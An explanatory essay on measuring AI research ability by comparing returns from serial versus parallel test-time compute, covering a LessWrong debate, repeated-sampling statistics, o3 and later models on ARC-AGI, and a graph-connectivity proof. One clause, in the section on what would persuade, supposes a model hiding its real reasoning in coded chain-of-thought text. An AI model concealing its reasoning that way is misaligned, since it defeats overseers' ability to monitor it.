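# Serial versus parallel compute returns as a test of autonomous research ability in AI

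## The proposed test and what it is meant to show

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before answering a hard question, a current model usually writes a chain of thought, which is working text where each token depends on the tokens before it. A longer chain takes more test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses on a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Researchers usually measure test-time compute in tokens or dollars.

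A model can be given more compute in two ways. With serial compute, later steps use the results of earlier ones, as in one long chain of thought or one long run by an agent (a model that works through tools such as a code editor). Parallel compute goes into separate attempts that share no information, and the user combines their results at the end. In early 2025, a writer on the forum LessWrong proposed comparing the returns from the two as a diagnostic. The writer argued that if a model's results on research problems improve much faster with serial than with parallel compute, the model can carry a long piece of research forward on its own. If parallel compute improves results just as fast, the model may only be making enough guesses that some succeed.

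### One budget, two ways to spend it

Suppose a user allows a model 100,000 tokens for a hard mathematics problem. The model can write one chain of 100,000 tokens, in which it tries an approach, finds a mistake, goes back and tries something better. Or it can write ten chains of 10,000 tokens, each starting from scratch. Both options use the same total number of tokens, so this is a comparison at a matched budget.

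The ten short chains produce ten answers, and the user needs a way to choose among them. Best-of-n means making n independent attempts and keeping the one that a verifier scores highest. The verifier, which judges each answer, can be a test suite, a proof checker, a live score or another trained model. Majority voting needs no verifier and returns the most common answer. If each short attempt has a 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of ten is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and a perfect verifier would pick a right answer whenever there was one. (The share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves is called coverage, or pass@k.) A vote would do far worse if 30% of the attempts made the same error, because that error would outnumber the right answer and more attempts would only make the wrong result more certain.

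A single long chain should beat independent sampling when the model can notice and redo its wrong steps. If a problem has ten steps and a model gets each one right half of the time, a complete attempt succeeds about once in 1,024 tries, so independent sampling needs roughly a thousand attempts, or ten thousand steps. A model that notices a wrong step at once and repeats it needs two tries per step on average, or twenty steps in all. An eleventh step roughly doubles the work for sampling but adds only two tries to the chain. A model that cannot tell a bad step from a good one gains nothing from continuing, so its long chain does no better than a single attempt.

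One more measure is necessary, because a test of research ability needs some scale for how hard a problem is. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, supply the usual one. They work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and they define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half of the time. Their suite held 170 tasks. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a person about a minute, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a piece of trading software with custom graphics-chip code takes eight hours. They timed professionals on most of the tasks, ran each model about eight times on each, and fitted the curve

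p(success) = σ((log h − log t) · β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, β sets how sharply success falls off with length, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h the probability is one half. Horizons at 80% success came out four to six times shorter. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, a figure that later models have long since overtaken. What matters for the diagnostic is that a time horizon counts human hours and not the model's own tokens. Difficulty can therefore go on one axis and compute on the other.

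### The three conditions

The proposal appeared in the comments on *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a LessWrong post about early signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI able to replace humans cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity. At the time, OpenAI had announced o3 but not yet released it. The post's fast scenario already contained a version of the idea, in which systems that think productively for long periods replace "clumsy" methods such as performing a task 1,000 times and keeping the best result.

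Two commenters, Thane Ruthenis and Daniel Kokotajlo, disagreed about whether language models were on that path. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, asked what feat in 2025 would change Ruthenis's mind. Ruthenis answered that inventing a new field of science would. Kokotajlo objected that by the time anyone observed this, there would probably be little time left to act on it. He suggested less ambitious milestones, such as being able to use AI agents in place of engineers on his staff, even though he does not program. Ruthenis then proposed a concrete feat that a fairly modest system might achieve.

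The test has three conditions. First, the complexity of the research and development (R&D) problems that a model can solve must grow "basically boundlessly" with serial compute. Second, it must grow much faster with serial compute than with parallel compute. Third, the human attention that the work requires, or "babysitting", must stay constant or grow very slowly as serial compute increases. Ruthenis meant these conditions to test whether a model can correct its own course without help and think strategically about a research problem.

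Requiring growth without a ceiling rules out a model that has learned to work for a certain length of time and no longer. On a returns curve, which plots performance against compute, usually on a logarithmic axis, such a model climbs and then goes flat. A weakness of the condition is that it doesn't specify how steep the climb should be. A straight line on a logarithmic axis never flattens, yet each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. A reader who returned to *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* after models had made much progress in mathematics still saw "considerably diminishing returns on problem-solving time", and the post's author tended to agree. Performance can show such diminishing returns and still grow without a ceiling.

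The comparison with parallel compute prevents a model from passing by sampling many answers. Ruthenis said that without it, o3 would probably have passed already, since its best scores may have come from generating thousands of reasoning chains and returning the most frequent answer.

The limit on human attention rules out having a person steer the run. The thread does not say this explicitly, but *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) does. When a person brainstorms with a model and picks out the promising suggestions, the person adds very little information, but the result depends on it. Ruthenis thought that, without the person, the models of the time would pick those good ideas no more often than by chance. If a run lasts ten times as long but needs a person to make ten times as many such choices, it would show the person's ability to do research rather than the model's.

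Research also suits this test better than, say, trivia because it is hard to do entirely in parallel. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, considers running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best. For a model with ten trillion parameters, even at one bit per parameter, that would mean trying 2 to the power of ten trillion settings. Real experiments also have what the essay calls serial depth, meaning that parts of them must wait for earlier computations to finish. Running more separate attempts does not remove that wait. Epoch AI adds that a project can use more compute at once if it can divide and recombine the work well, and gives teams of AI agents as an example. Such teams complicate the test, because Ruthenis allowed the compute to go to a "research fleet" as well as to a single model, and agents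 that share findings are not making independent attempts. The natural reading is that a fleet's serial compute grows with how long it runs, and its parallel compute with how many members work in isolation.

### Templates, or a matter of degree

The proposal rested on a theory of what language models lack. In the comments on *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Ruthenis listed innovation, reliability, solving problems that fit no familiar pattern, and "compounding returns on problem-solving time". People do much better on a hard task when they have longer to work on it, and Ruthenis said that AI systems do not. Ruthenis suggested that this is because humans work from the bottom up, building a new model of the problem and reshaping it until it fits. A language model works from the top down, retrieving the closest match from a huge store of patterns and filling in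 the details. Ruthenis compared the human approach to colouring an irregular shape with a pencil, and the language model's to covering the shape with ready-made paper cut-outs. Enough cut-outs can match the shape as closely as one likes, but more complicated shapes require far larger collections.

Ruthenis applied the same picture to sustained action, proposing that a model has a library of "agency templates", patterns for making decisions over the course of a task. Training on chains of thought adds longer and better templates, but the model's ability to stay on target would always be limited by "the length and the expressiveness of the templates". *A Bear Case*, which Ruthenis posted on 5 March 2025, describes real agency as staying on target even after the task has become very complex relative to what the model memorised at the start. Ruthenis offered the theory as speculative, did not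 claim to know why models would be limited in this way, and said that new models could refute it.

Kokotajlo doubted nearly every part of this. He did not accept that top-down and bottom-up thinking are separate kinds, and if they are ends of a spectrum, he was willing to bet that models had moved along it in recent years. He was not convinced that the distinction matters much for general intelligence, and he thought it even less likely to matter for the event he was trying to predict first, a fivefold speed-up of AI R&D. He added that humans do not stay on target for an arbitrarily long time either.

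He also explained why progress might be invisible. Under *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, he supposed that GPT-2 was four standard deviations worse than the average human at innovation and reliability, GPT-3 three, GPT-4 two, and o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model) one. Observers would have seen no novel inventions from any of these models, even though they had improved steadily.

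Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 version from late 2023 and 32 by o1. Repeating an unsuccessful action accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures but only 2 of o1's. Noticing that one is stuck is the sort of skill Kokotajlo had in mind, and it improved within about a year. But o1 gave up too early in 16 cases, compared with 8 for GPT-4, though o1's failures came from harder tasks, so the two sets are not quite comparable. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis complained that the environments in METR's tasks were unrealistically clean. Kwa and colleagues had already checked for this by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. Models did worse on messier tasks of a given length, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

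This favours Kokotajlo on whether anything was improving. It cannot show whether the templates were getting longer or a general skill was getting better, because both theories predict that each new model will manage longer tasks than the last. Their predictions differ only when the same model is given longer to work. The model should stop making progress if it relies on a library of fixed-length templates, but continue if it has a general ability to correct course. This is the best argument for looking at a returns curve instead of a series of model releases.

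### What would persuade, and what would not

Kokotajlo proposed a different milestone. He would give an AI system his documents on an AI alignment research agenda, for example on whether chains of thought faithfully reflect a model's reasoning. The system would implement the agenda and write up its results and takeaways. It could talk with him once a day for 20 minutes while it worked.

Ruthenis guessed that this would arrive at about the same time as the three conditions, but thought it could also come sooner or later. It might come sooner, and fail to convince, because the project has a fixed length. That length is much more than the models of the day could reliably manage, but a long enough template could still cover it. The result would then be some evidence that AI can accelerate AI research, and weaker evidence that language models can reach general intelligence. It might come later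 if somebody found a way to extend productive serial thinking indefinitely, but the compute or memory required rose steeply with the length of the chain. Good evidence for boundless scaling could then appear well before anyone could run a chain lasting weeks. Ruthenis thought the later arrival more plausible. In that case the diagnostic has a practical advantage, because researchers can measure a slope with little compute long before they can run a whole project.

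Kokotajlo then asked whether a specific hypothetical case would count. In it, researchers can run a model with 10 tokens of thought, then 100, then 1,000, and so on. At a million tokens, the model solves MATH, a collection of competition problems, and some easier questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. At around a billion, it begins to solve a decent share of the medium problems in FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark.

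For mathematics, Ruthenis said no. The long chain could consist of candidate proofs that the model generates, checks with a learned proof-checking routine, and discards one after another. Ruthenis added, correctly, that such a system would mostly fail the comparison with parallel compute. But Kokotajlo's scenario included no parallel runs, and a rising serial curve cannot answer the question by itself.

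Ruthenis would be persuaded by a comparable result on a more open-ended task that calls for "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas deserve the effort. METR's benchmark might qualify if a model completed a significantly larger fraction of it with a billion tokens than with a million. In a later edit, Ruthenis accepted mathematics too, if a sample of the chain of thought showed the model approaching the problem strategically and its real reasoning was not hidden in the text in some code. Kokotajlo replied that published chains of thought from o1, o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek already seemed to show qualitative thinking, with failed attempts and backtracking much like a person's. Ruthenis, who was experimenting with DeepSeek's R1 at the time, agreed that the models were not searching by brute force, but did not think they were strategic enough to use a billion tokens productively.

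Both were pleased to have found something to watch for, but it was not yet a usable test. Nobody had put a number on "much faster" or chosen a set of problems, and Ruthenis admitted to not having thought through all the ways a system could technically pass without being convincing.

### Reading the two curves

For a fixed model and a set of research problems, the two returns curves, one for serial compute and one for parallel compute, can form four patterns.

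If neither curve rises, and the model was not already solving nearly all of the problems at the start, it shows no research ability on them at these budgets. Neither longer thinking nor more attempts help, which often means that the model lacks some fact or method that the problems require.

If only the parallel curve rises, the model can sometimes produce a right answer, which the verifier or the vote then picks out, but the model does not use extra time to build on its own work. This counts as a failure on the diagnostic, however high the final score. The answer may still be valuable, because a proof is equally valid whether it came from the first attempt or the nine-thousandth.

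Ruthenis was looking for a rise in the serial curve alone. In that case, the later parts of the run must be using the earlier ones, since fresh starts with the same total budget achieve nothing. But the rise may only reflect the length of the output. If a task takes 50,000 tokens to write out, attempts of 10,000 tokens will all fail, whatever the model's ability. Each parallel attempt therefore needs enough tokens to finish.

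When both curves rise, the result depends on the gap between them, which can usefully be measured as the multiple of compute that parallel attempts need to match a single chain. Suppose that a model solves 20% of a problem set with 100,000 tokens, and that every tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points in a single chain but 10 points in separate attempts. Reaching 40% then takes a million tokens in series and ten million in parallel, a multiple of ten. Reaching 60% takes ten million in series and a billion in parallel, a multiple of a hundred. "Much faster" ought to mean that the multiple grows like this as the problems get harder. If it stays at ten, the long chain only achieves the same results with less compute. The multiple also depends on how the experimenter picks a winner among the parallel attempts, because using a weak vote instead of a good verifier will make any serial method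 look better than it is.

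## Repeated sampling and the o3 results on ARC-AGI

Much of the shape of the parallel curve follows from simple probability, before anyone runs an experiment. If a model solves a problem with probability p on any one attempt, all k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so coverage on that problem is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At p = 1%, this comes to about 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. For small p, 1/p attempts give roughly a 63% chance of success and 3/p give roughly 95%, so a problem with a tenth of the success rate needs about ten times as many attempts. If p is zero, coverage is zero for any k.

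With enough attempts, a majority vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. If 40% of attempts at a problem give the right answer and the other 60% divide equally among six errors, a single attempt is usually wrong. A vote over 100 attempts is almost always right, because the right answer gets around 40 votes and each error around 10. If instead 30% of attempts are right and 45% make the same error, a vote over 100 attempts is right about 4% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 practically never. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right, still reaches 97% on this second problem after ten attempts.

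Some tasks have no right answer but a continuous score, such as the speed of a program. The useful quantity is then the expected score of the best attempt, E[M], where M is the highest of n scores. For any positive number t, Jensen's inequality gives exp(t·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)]. The largest of n positive terms cannot exceed their sum, so the right-hand side is at most n·E[exp(tX)], where X is the score of a single attempt. Taking logarithms and dividing by t leaves

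E[M] ≤ (ln n)/t + (ln E[exp(tX)])/t.

Only the first term contains n, so for a fixed t the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the second term is t/2, and the best choice of t lowers the bound to √(2 ln n). This bound is 3.0 standard deviations above the mean for 100 attempts and 4.3 for 10,000, while the exact expected values are about 2.5 and 3.9. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts therefore improves the expected best result by roughly 1.3 standard deviations.

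The argument fails when E[exp(tX)] is infinite for every positive t, as it is for heavy-tailed distributions. If the chance of a score above x falls only as 1/x², the best score from n attempts grows like √n, so a hundredfold increase in attempts makes the best score about ten times higher. Research ideas may well be distributed like this, with a few worth far more than all the others. Parallel attempts would then be a good use of compute, provided that somebody can recognise the exceptional idea.

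### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured these effects on models that are now long out of date. They used two sets of mathematical word problems (the grade-school set GSM8K and the harder MATH), competition problems written in Lean (a language in which a computer can check proofs), programming-contest problems, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. Two of Meta's Llama-3 models made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in the first four sets. A DeepSeek model made 250 attempts at each software issue, and each attempt was a whole session of reading and editing code with tools.

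Coverage rose smoothly on all five. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on the contest problems, but Pythia, a family of small research models, solved none of them even with 10,000 attempts. In many cases each tenfold increase in attempts added roughly the same number of percentage points, over as much as four orders of magnitude. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved more of the software issues than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price.

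A proof checker or a test suite can turn higher coverage directly into solved problems. The word problems had no such verifier, so Brown and colleagues chose answers by majority vote, by taking the attempt that a reward model (a model trained to score answers) scored highest, or by a vote weighted by those scores. On MATH, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any selection method was from 40.50% to 41.41%. All three methods levelled off between 100 and several hundred attempts. Voting levels off because a right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts will never be the most common one. The early votes can still help a lot. For example, voting raised the score of Minerva, an older mathematics model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on MATH, according to lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026),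 a course on reinforcement learning.

Coverage can also overstate a model's ability, because lucky guesses count when only the final answer is checked. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters reached 57% coverage on MATH, up from 0.27% with a single attempt, and it probably did not reason its way to all of those answers. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, but these came from the much larger Llama model on grade-school problems. Unreliable tests can inflate coverage too. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code, so a system that makes 250 attempts has many chances to pass them by luck.

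The experiment covered only parallel compute. The model made each attempt without access to the others, and on the contest and Lean problems it could not see error messages and try again. The paper suggests adding such feedback as an improvement.

### Why the curves are smooth

On a single problem with p = 1%, coverage climbs from 10% to 90% between about 10 and 230 attempts and is nearly flat after that. Coverage on a whole benchmark, however, keeps climbing steadily over four orders of magnitude. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reexamined the Pythia results on 128 MATH problems in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* to explain this difference. They found that the chance of failure on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts, and that the slower, steadier curve appeared only in the average across problems.

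For example, suppose a benchmark has four equal groups of problems, and a model's success rates on them are 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Average coverage is 3% with one attempt, 19% with ten, 43% with 100, 68% with 1,000 and 91% with 10,000. After the first step, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 24 points, because the model solves nearly all of one group and begins to solve the next. Coverage plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts is therefore almost a straight line.

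Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the negative logarithm of average coverage falls in proportion to k⁻ᵇ, where k is the number of attempts, if the density of problems with single-attempt success rate p behaves like pᵇ⁻¹ as p approaches zero. Under mild assumptions, the converse also holds. When coverage is high, the negative logarithm is close to the share of problems still unsolved, so with b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts would roughly halve that share. One can therefore forecast the coverage curve from the distribution of single-attempt success rates, and their method needed two to four orders of magnitude less compute than fitting a line to the curve.

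Even when the parallel curve rises steadily, the model is not improving as it works, and its ten-thousandth attempt is no better than its first. The slope depends on the mix of easy and hard problems as well as on the model, and an experimenter could flatten it by adding very hard problems. Serial and parallel curves from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

### Reading a logarithmic compute axis

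Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) argues that putting compute on a logarithmic axis makes results look better than they are. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a chart on which accuracy in a mathematics competition rose in a nearly straight line, with no numbers on the compute axis. On a logarithmic axis, such a line means that the compute required rises exponentially with accuracy. Brown and colleagues' results show that brute force also produces such a line. The essay speculates that o1 did better than brute force, but the published data were not enough to confirm this or to show by how much.

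Judging a method requires comparing its curve with another over the same range of compute. A method whose curve has the same slope but lies further to the left saves a constant factor of compute, while one with a steeper curve saves more as difficulty increases. Forethought gives the example of alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip moves that cannot affect its choice. The compute needed to look further ahead still grows exponentially, but the exponent is half as large, which doubles the slope. A better method may also reach a higher plateau. The essay recommends plotting brute force and human performance alongside a new model, and the diagnostic's second condition is essentially the comparison with brute force.

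### Six samples or 1,024

Ruthenis had in mind o3's performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that the researcher François Chollet published in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark.

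Repeated sampling had already done well on these puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per puzzle and verified each one by running it on the example pairs. This scored 43%, while GPT-4o answering directly got 9% on the public puzzles and 5% on a private set. Greenblatt's accuracy also rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of programs. ARC Prize estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle.

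In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 at two settings that OpenAI chose, one with six samples per puzzle and the other with 1,024. The table gives the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), with costs calculated at $80 per million tokens.

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per sample | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
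| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 56,000 | $27 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 56,000 | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | 46,000 | $22 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | 23,000 | $1,900 |

The higher setting used its extra compute to make about 170 times as many attempts, not to think for longer on each one. Dividing the tokens by the number of samples gives the same average length at both settings on the semi-private puzzles, and a shorter average at the higher setting on the public ones. The extra attempts raised the semi-private score by 11.8 points, or about five points for each tenfold increase.

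Tokens are a better measure here than dollars because ARC Prize has changed the price per token twice since it first published the cost. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* gives the original price of the cheaper public run as $6,677. At $80 per million tokens, the same run comes to about $8,900.

ARC Prize did not report how OpenAI combined the samples. Ruthenis guessed that the system returned the most frequent answer, which is plausible. *OpenAI's o3*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out that OpenAI's first charts for o1 had included a majority vote over 64 samples, and that the ARC results also relied on parallel generation. A majority vote would explain a modest gain from more samples. When the right answer is only slightly more common than its closest rival, a vote over six samples will often pick the wrong one by chance, while a vote over 1,024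 rarely will. Once those close cases are settled, more samples don't help, because the puzzles left unsolved are ones on which the model favours a wrong answer.

The increase in o3's score came from independent attempts, so it is no evidence that o3 could get further with a problem by working on it for longer. Without the second condition, the result would look like progress towards the diagnostic, because the score rose with compute and nobody had to steer the model. ARC Prize concluded that performance on novel tasks "does improve with increased compute".

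Sampling also doesn't explain all of o3's score. With six samples, o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o had with 2,048 programs, and ARC Prize argued that brute force could not account for the difference. Some of the lead came from OpenAI training the o3 preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. Forethought adds that nobody had tested o1 and o3 at the same cost, so the gap between them on the chart was not a like-for-like comparison.

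The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 provides a little evidence about serial compute, because users could set how long it reasoned before answering. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the semi-private puzzles at the low setting and 53% at medium. The preview gained as much with 170 times the samples, while the medium setting cost only about twice as much as the low one on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two versions were different models and points are easier to gain in the middle of the scale than near the top. The serial curve also has just two usable points, because the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles at the high setting.

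### ARC-AGI after o3

ARC-AGI-1 no longer distinguishes between leading models. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 was solving more than 90% of the puzzles on each of the benchmark's first two versions, at very little cost per puzzle, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Models no longer need thousands of samples, perhaps partly because the puzzles have become familiar. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. The paper argues that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. It cites a chain of thought in which Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own code for colours, although the prompt contained neither the code nor the benchmark's name. A high score from a single attempt could therefore come from a large template library like the one Ruthenis described.

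The third version of the benchmark makes guessing much less useful. It consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human. The designers checked that a million random moves would not complete any level beyond the introductory one. In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% by September. At its maximum reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

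Astra's result depended heavily on whether it could build on its earlier work. In one scaffold, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7%. The other scaffold, which produced the 99.9%, also preserved its internal reasoning from one request to the next. Keeping the reasoning helped most at the low reasoning setting, where the score rose from 17.5% to 98.0%. It also reduced total tokens by 49% across the cases Astra solved in both scaffolds. ARC Prize did not compare either scaffold with isolated attempts on the same budget.

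## Graph connectivity: a problem where one long chain beats exponentially many short ones

For a few problems, a proof can show how one long chain compares with many short ones. These proofs use the depth of a computation, which is the number of steps that have to happen one after another no matter how many processors share the work. For example, adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions in total. But a large enough group of people could add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds, so the depth is ten.

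Almost all current language models are transformers, networks with a fixed stack of layers. Each layer updates every position in the text at the same time, using an operation called attention to bring in information from other positions. A model with 96 layers does 96 steps of serial work per token, whether the prompt describes a graph with ten points or ten thousand. It can do more serial work only by writing a chain of thought, because it reads each token it has written before producing the next. A chain of T tokens allows about 96 × T steps. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that such a model needs only 96 steps to process 32,768 tokens of existing text during training, but 3,145,728 steps to write that many itself.

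### TC⁰, NC and P

Theorists describe depth with Boolean circuits, networks of simple gates that turn input bits into a yes-or-no answer. The number of gates measures the total work, and the longest path from an input to the output measures the depth.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input gets. The number of gates may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, the circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. NC allows the depth to grow, but only as a fixed power of the logarithm of the input length. For example, combining 1,024 successive shuffles of five cards into one takes ten rounds of pairing, and doubling the number of shuffles adds one round. P contains every problem that a step-by-step algorithm can solve in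 polynomial time, including those for which nobody knows a shallow circuit.

Under realistic limits on numerical precision, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass, according to a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Adding a chain of thought whose length grows only as the logarithm of the input length does not take it beyond TC⁰. With chains of polynomial length and a slightly simplified form of attention, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. Longer chains should therefore let a model of fixed size solve problems that it otherwise could not, though this depends on TC⁰ and P being different, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

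### The graph task

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, used this theory to compare serial and parallel compute. In their task, a model receives a graph (a set of points, or vertices, joined by lines, or edges) as a list of edges in random order, along with a starting vertex s and two possible targets, t₁ and t₂. Exactly one target is connected to s, and the model has to say which. A random guess is right half the time.

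The main theorem shows that a single chain of polynomial length can solve every instance, because it has room for breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from the start. But a majority vote over any polynomial number of constant-length chains fails. For infinitely many graph sizes n, there is a graph on which the vote is right with probability below 1/2 + 1/n.

The proof is by contradiction. A constant number of passes through a transformer amounts to a constant-depth circuit, and sampling the tokens at random only adds random bits to its input. The vote adds one majority gate. If the vote did better than this bound on every large graph, enough repetitions would make it almost always right, and some fixed choice of the random bits would then work for all graphs of a given size. This would give a TC⁰ circuit for connectivity, which would put all of L inside TC⁰, where L is the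 class of problems solvable with memory that grows only logarithmically with input size. Theorists think this is very unlikely, and the theorem assumes it is false.

The theorem shows that the number of short chains must grow faster than any polynomial, which is weaker than the exponential gap in the paper's subtitle, *A Long Chain-of-Thought Can Be Worth Exponentially Many Short Ones*. It also covers only chains of constant length. To compare longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues used a simpler model of what a chain can do. In this model, a chain explores the graph through queries that each return the neighbours of one vertex. The number of queries cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the chain's length. They had reasons to expect transformers to behave like this, but they acknowledge that the assumption has no direct theoretical backing.

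### Two paths, worked by hand

Suppose the graph consists of two separate paths with eight vertices each:

7 – 12 – 3 – 15 – 9 – 1 – 14 – 5

10 – 2 – 16 – 6 – 11 – 4 – 13 – 8

The model gets only a shuffled list of edges and must determine whether 7 is connected to 5 or to 8. A chain that queries 7, then 12, then 3, and so on reaches 5 after seven queries, which shows that 7 is connected to 5.

A chain with three queries gets only as far as 15. If the edges 15–9 and 6–11 were replaced by 15–11 and 6–9, vertex 7 would be connected to 8, but the three queries would return the same neighbours. Since the labels are random, the two graphs are equally likely, and the chain can only guess. Running a thousand such chains does not help, because each starts at 7 and finds the same four vertices, so their vote is still right half of the time.

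An individual chain does no better by starting elsewhere. There are seven places where the two paths could cross over in this way, and each query can rule out at most two of them, so three queries always leave at least one open. In general, for paths of L vertices, a chain with at most (L − 2)/2 queries is right with probability exactly one half. Several chains that start in different places might together uncover every edge, but a vote uses only their final answers, not the pieces of path they found.

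This example has a weakness as evidence about serial compute, because the short chains have no room to reach the end. To address this, Mirtaheri and colleagues designed a second kind of graph, in which even chains long enough to follow the shortest route usually fail.

### Junctions

A bridge graph is a row of d junctions with two routes from each junction to the next, one of length l and the other of length 2l. The shortest path through the graph has length d × l. The two routes look the same for the first l steps, so at each junction a chain picks the short one at best half of the time.

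A chain allowed 1.2 times as many queries as the shortest path requires will arrive only if it takes the long route at no more than a fifth of the junctions. The table shows how quickly this becomes unlikely, assuming that every choice is a fair coin toss and a chain guesses if it runs out of queries. The last two columns give the number of chains needed to be right two-thirds of the time, first with a majority vote and then with a verifier that recognises a complete path.

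| Junctions | Chance that a short chain arrives | Chains needed with a vote | Chains needed with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | about 60 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.59% | about 5,300 | 69 |
| 40 | 0.009% | about 22 million | about 4,450 |

A single chain with 2.5 times as many queries always reaches the target, because it has enough queries to go back and try the other routes at every junction. Voting does much worse than the verifier because the few chains that reach the target have to outweigh the random errors of all the others.

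Mirtaheri and colleagues proved the general result for algorithms that explore outwards from the start. For any δ between 0 and 1, a suitable chain with (1 + δ) · 2ld queries succeeds with probability at least 1 − exp(−dδ²/2). With (1 − δ) · 1.5ld queries, no chain succeeds with probability above 1/2 + exp(−0.75δ²d). As the number of junctions increases, the short chain's advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially, so a vote needs exponentially many chains. Parallel attempts therefore need a growing multiple of the serial compute as the problem gets harder, as Ruthenis's second condition requires.

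### Experiments on the graph task

Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on bridge graphs with dead ends. One model was trained on examples that showed only the shortest path. The other two were trained on examples from depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it goes, then backs up and tries another. One of these two was trained on only the path the search ended up taking, and the other on every vertex the search visited, including its wrong turns. All three models had the same number of training tokens. On graphs of depth five, the model trained on full searches always found a valid route. The model trained on search paths did so 11.16% of the time, and the one trained on shortest paths 0.0%.

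The shortest-path model did about as well as choosing a path at random. There are three ways to leave the start and four new ways to leave each later junction, so the chance of guessing the whole shortest path at depth d is 1/(3 × 4ᵈ⁻¹), or 1 in 768 at depth five. Best-of-n with a verifier improved at the rate this probability predicts. At that rate, reaching 95% accuracy takes about 110 samples at depth three and nearly 1,800 at depth five.

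A model trained without examples of wrong turns is a weak baseline, so a fairer test is to run the full-search model with different limits on chain length. One longer chain from this model always beat several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens.

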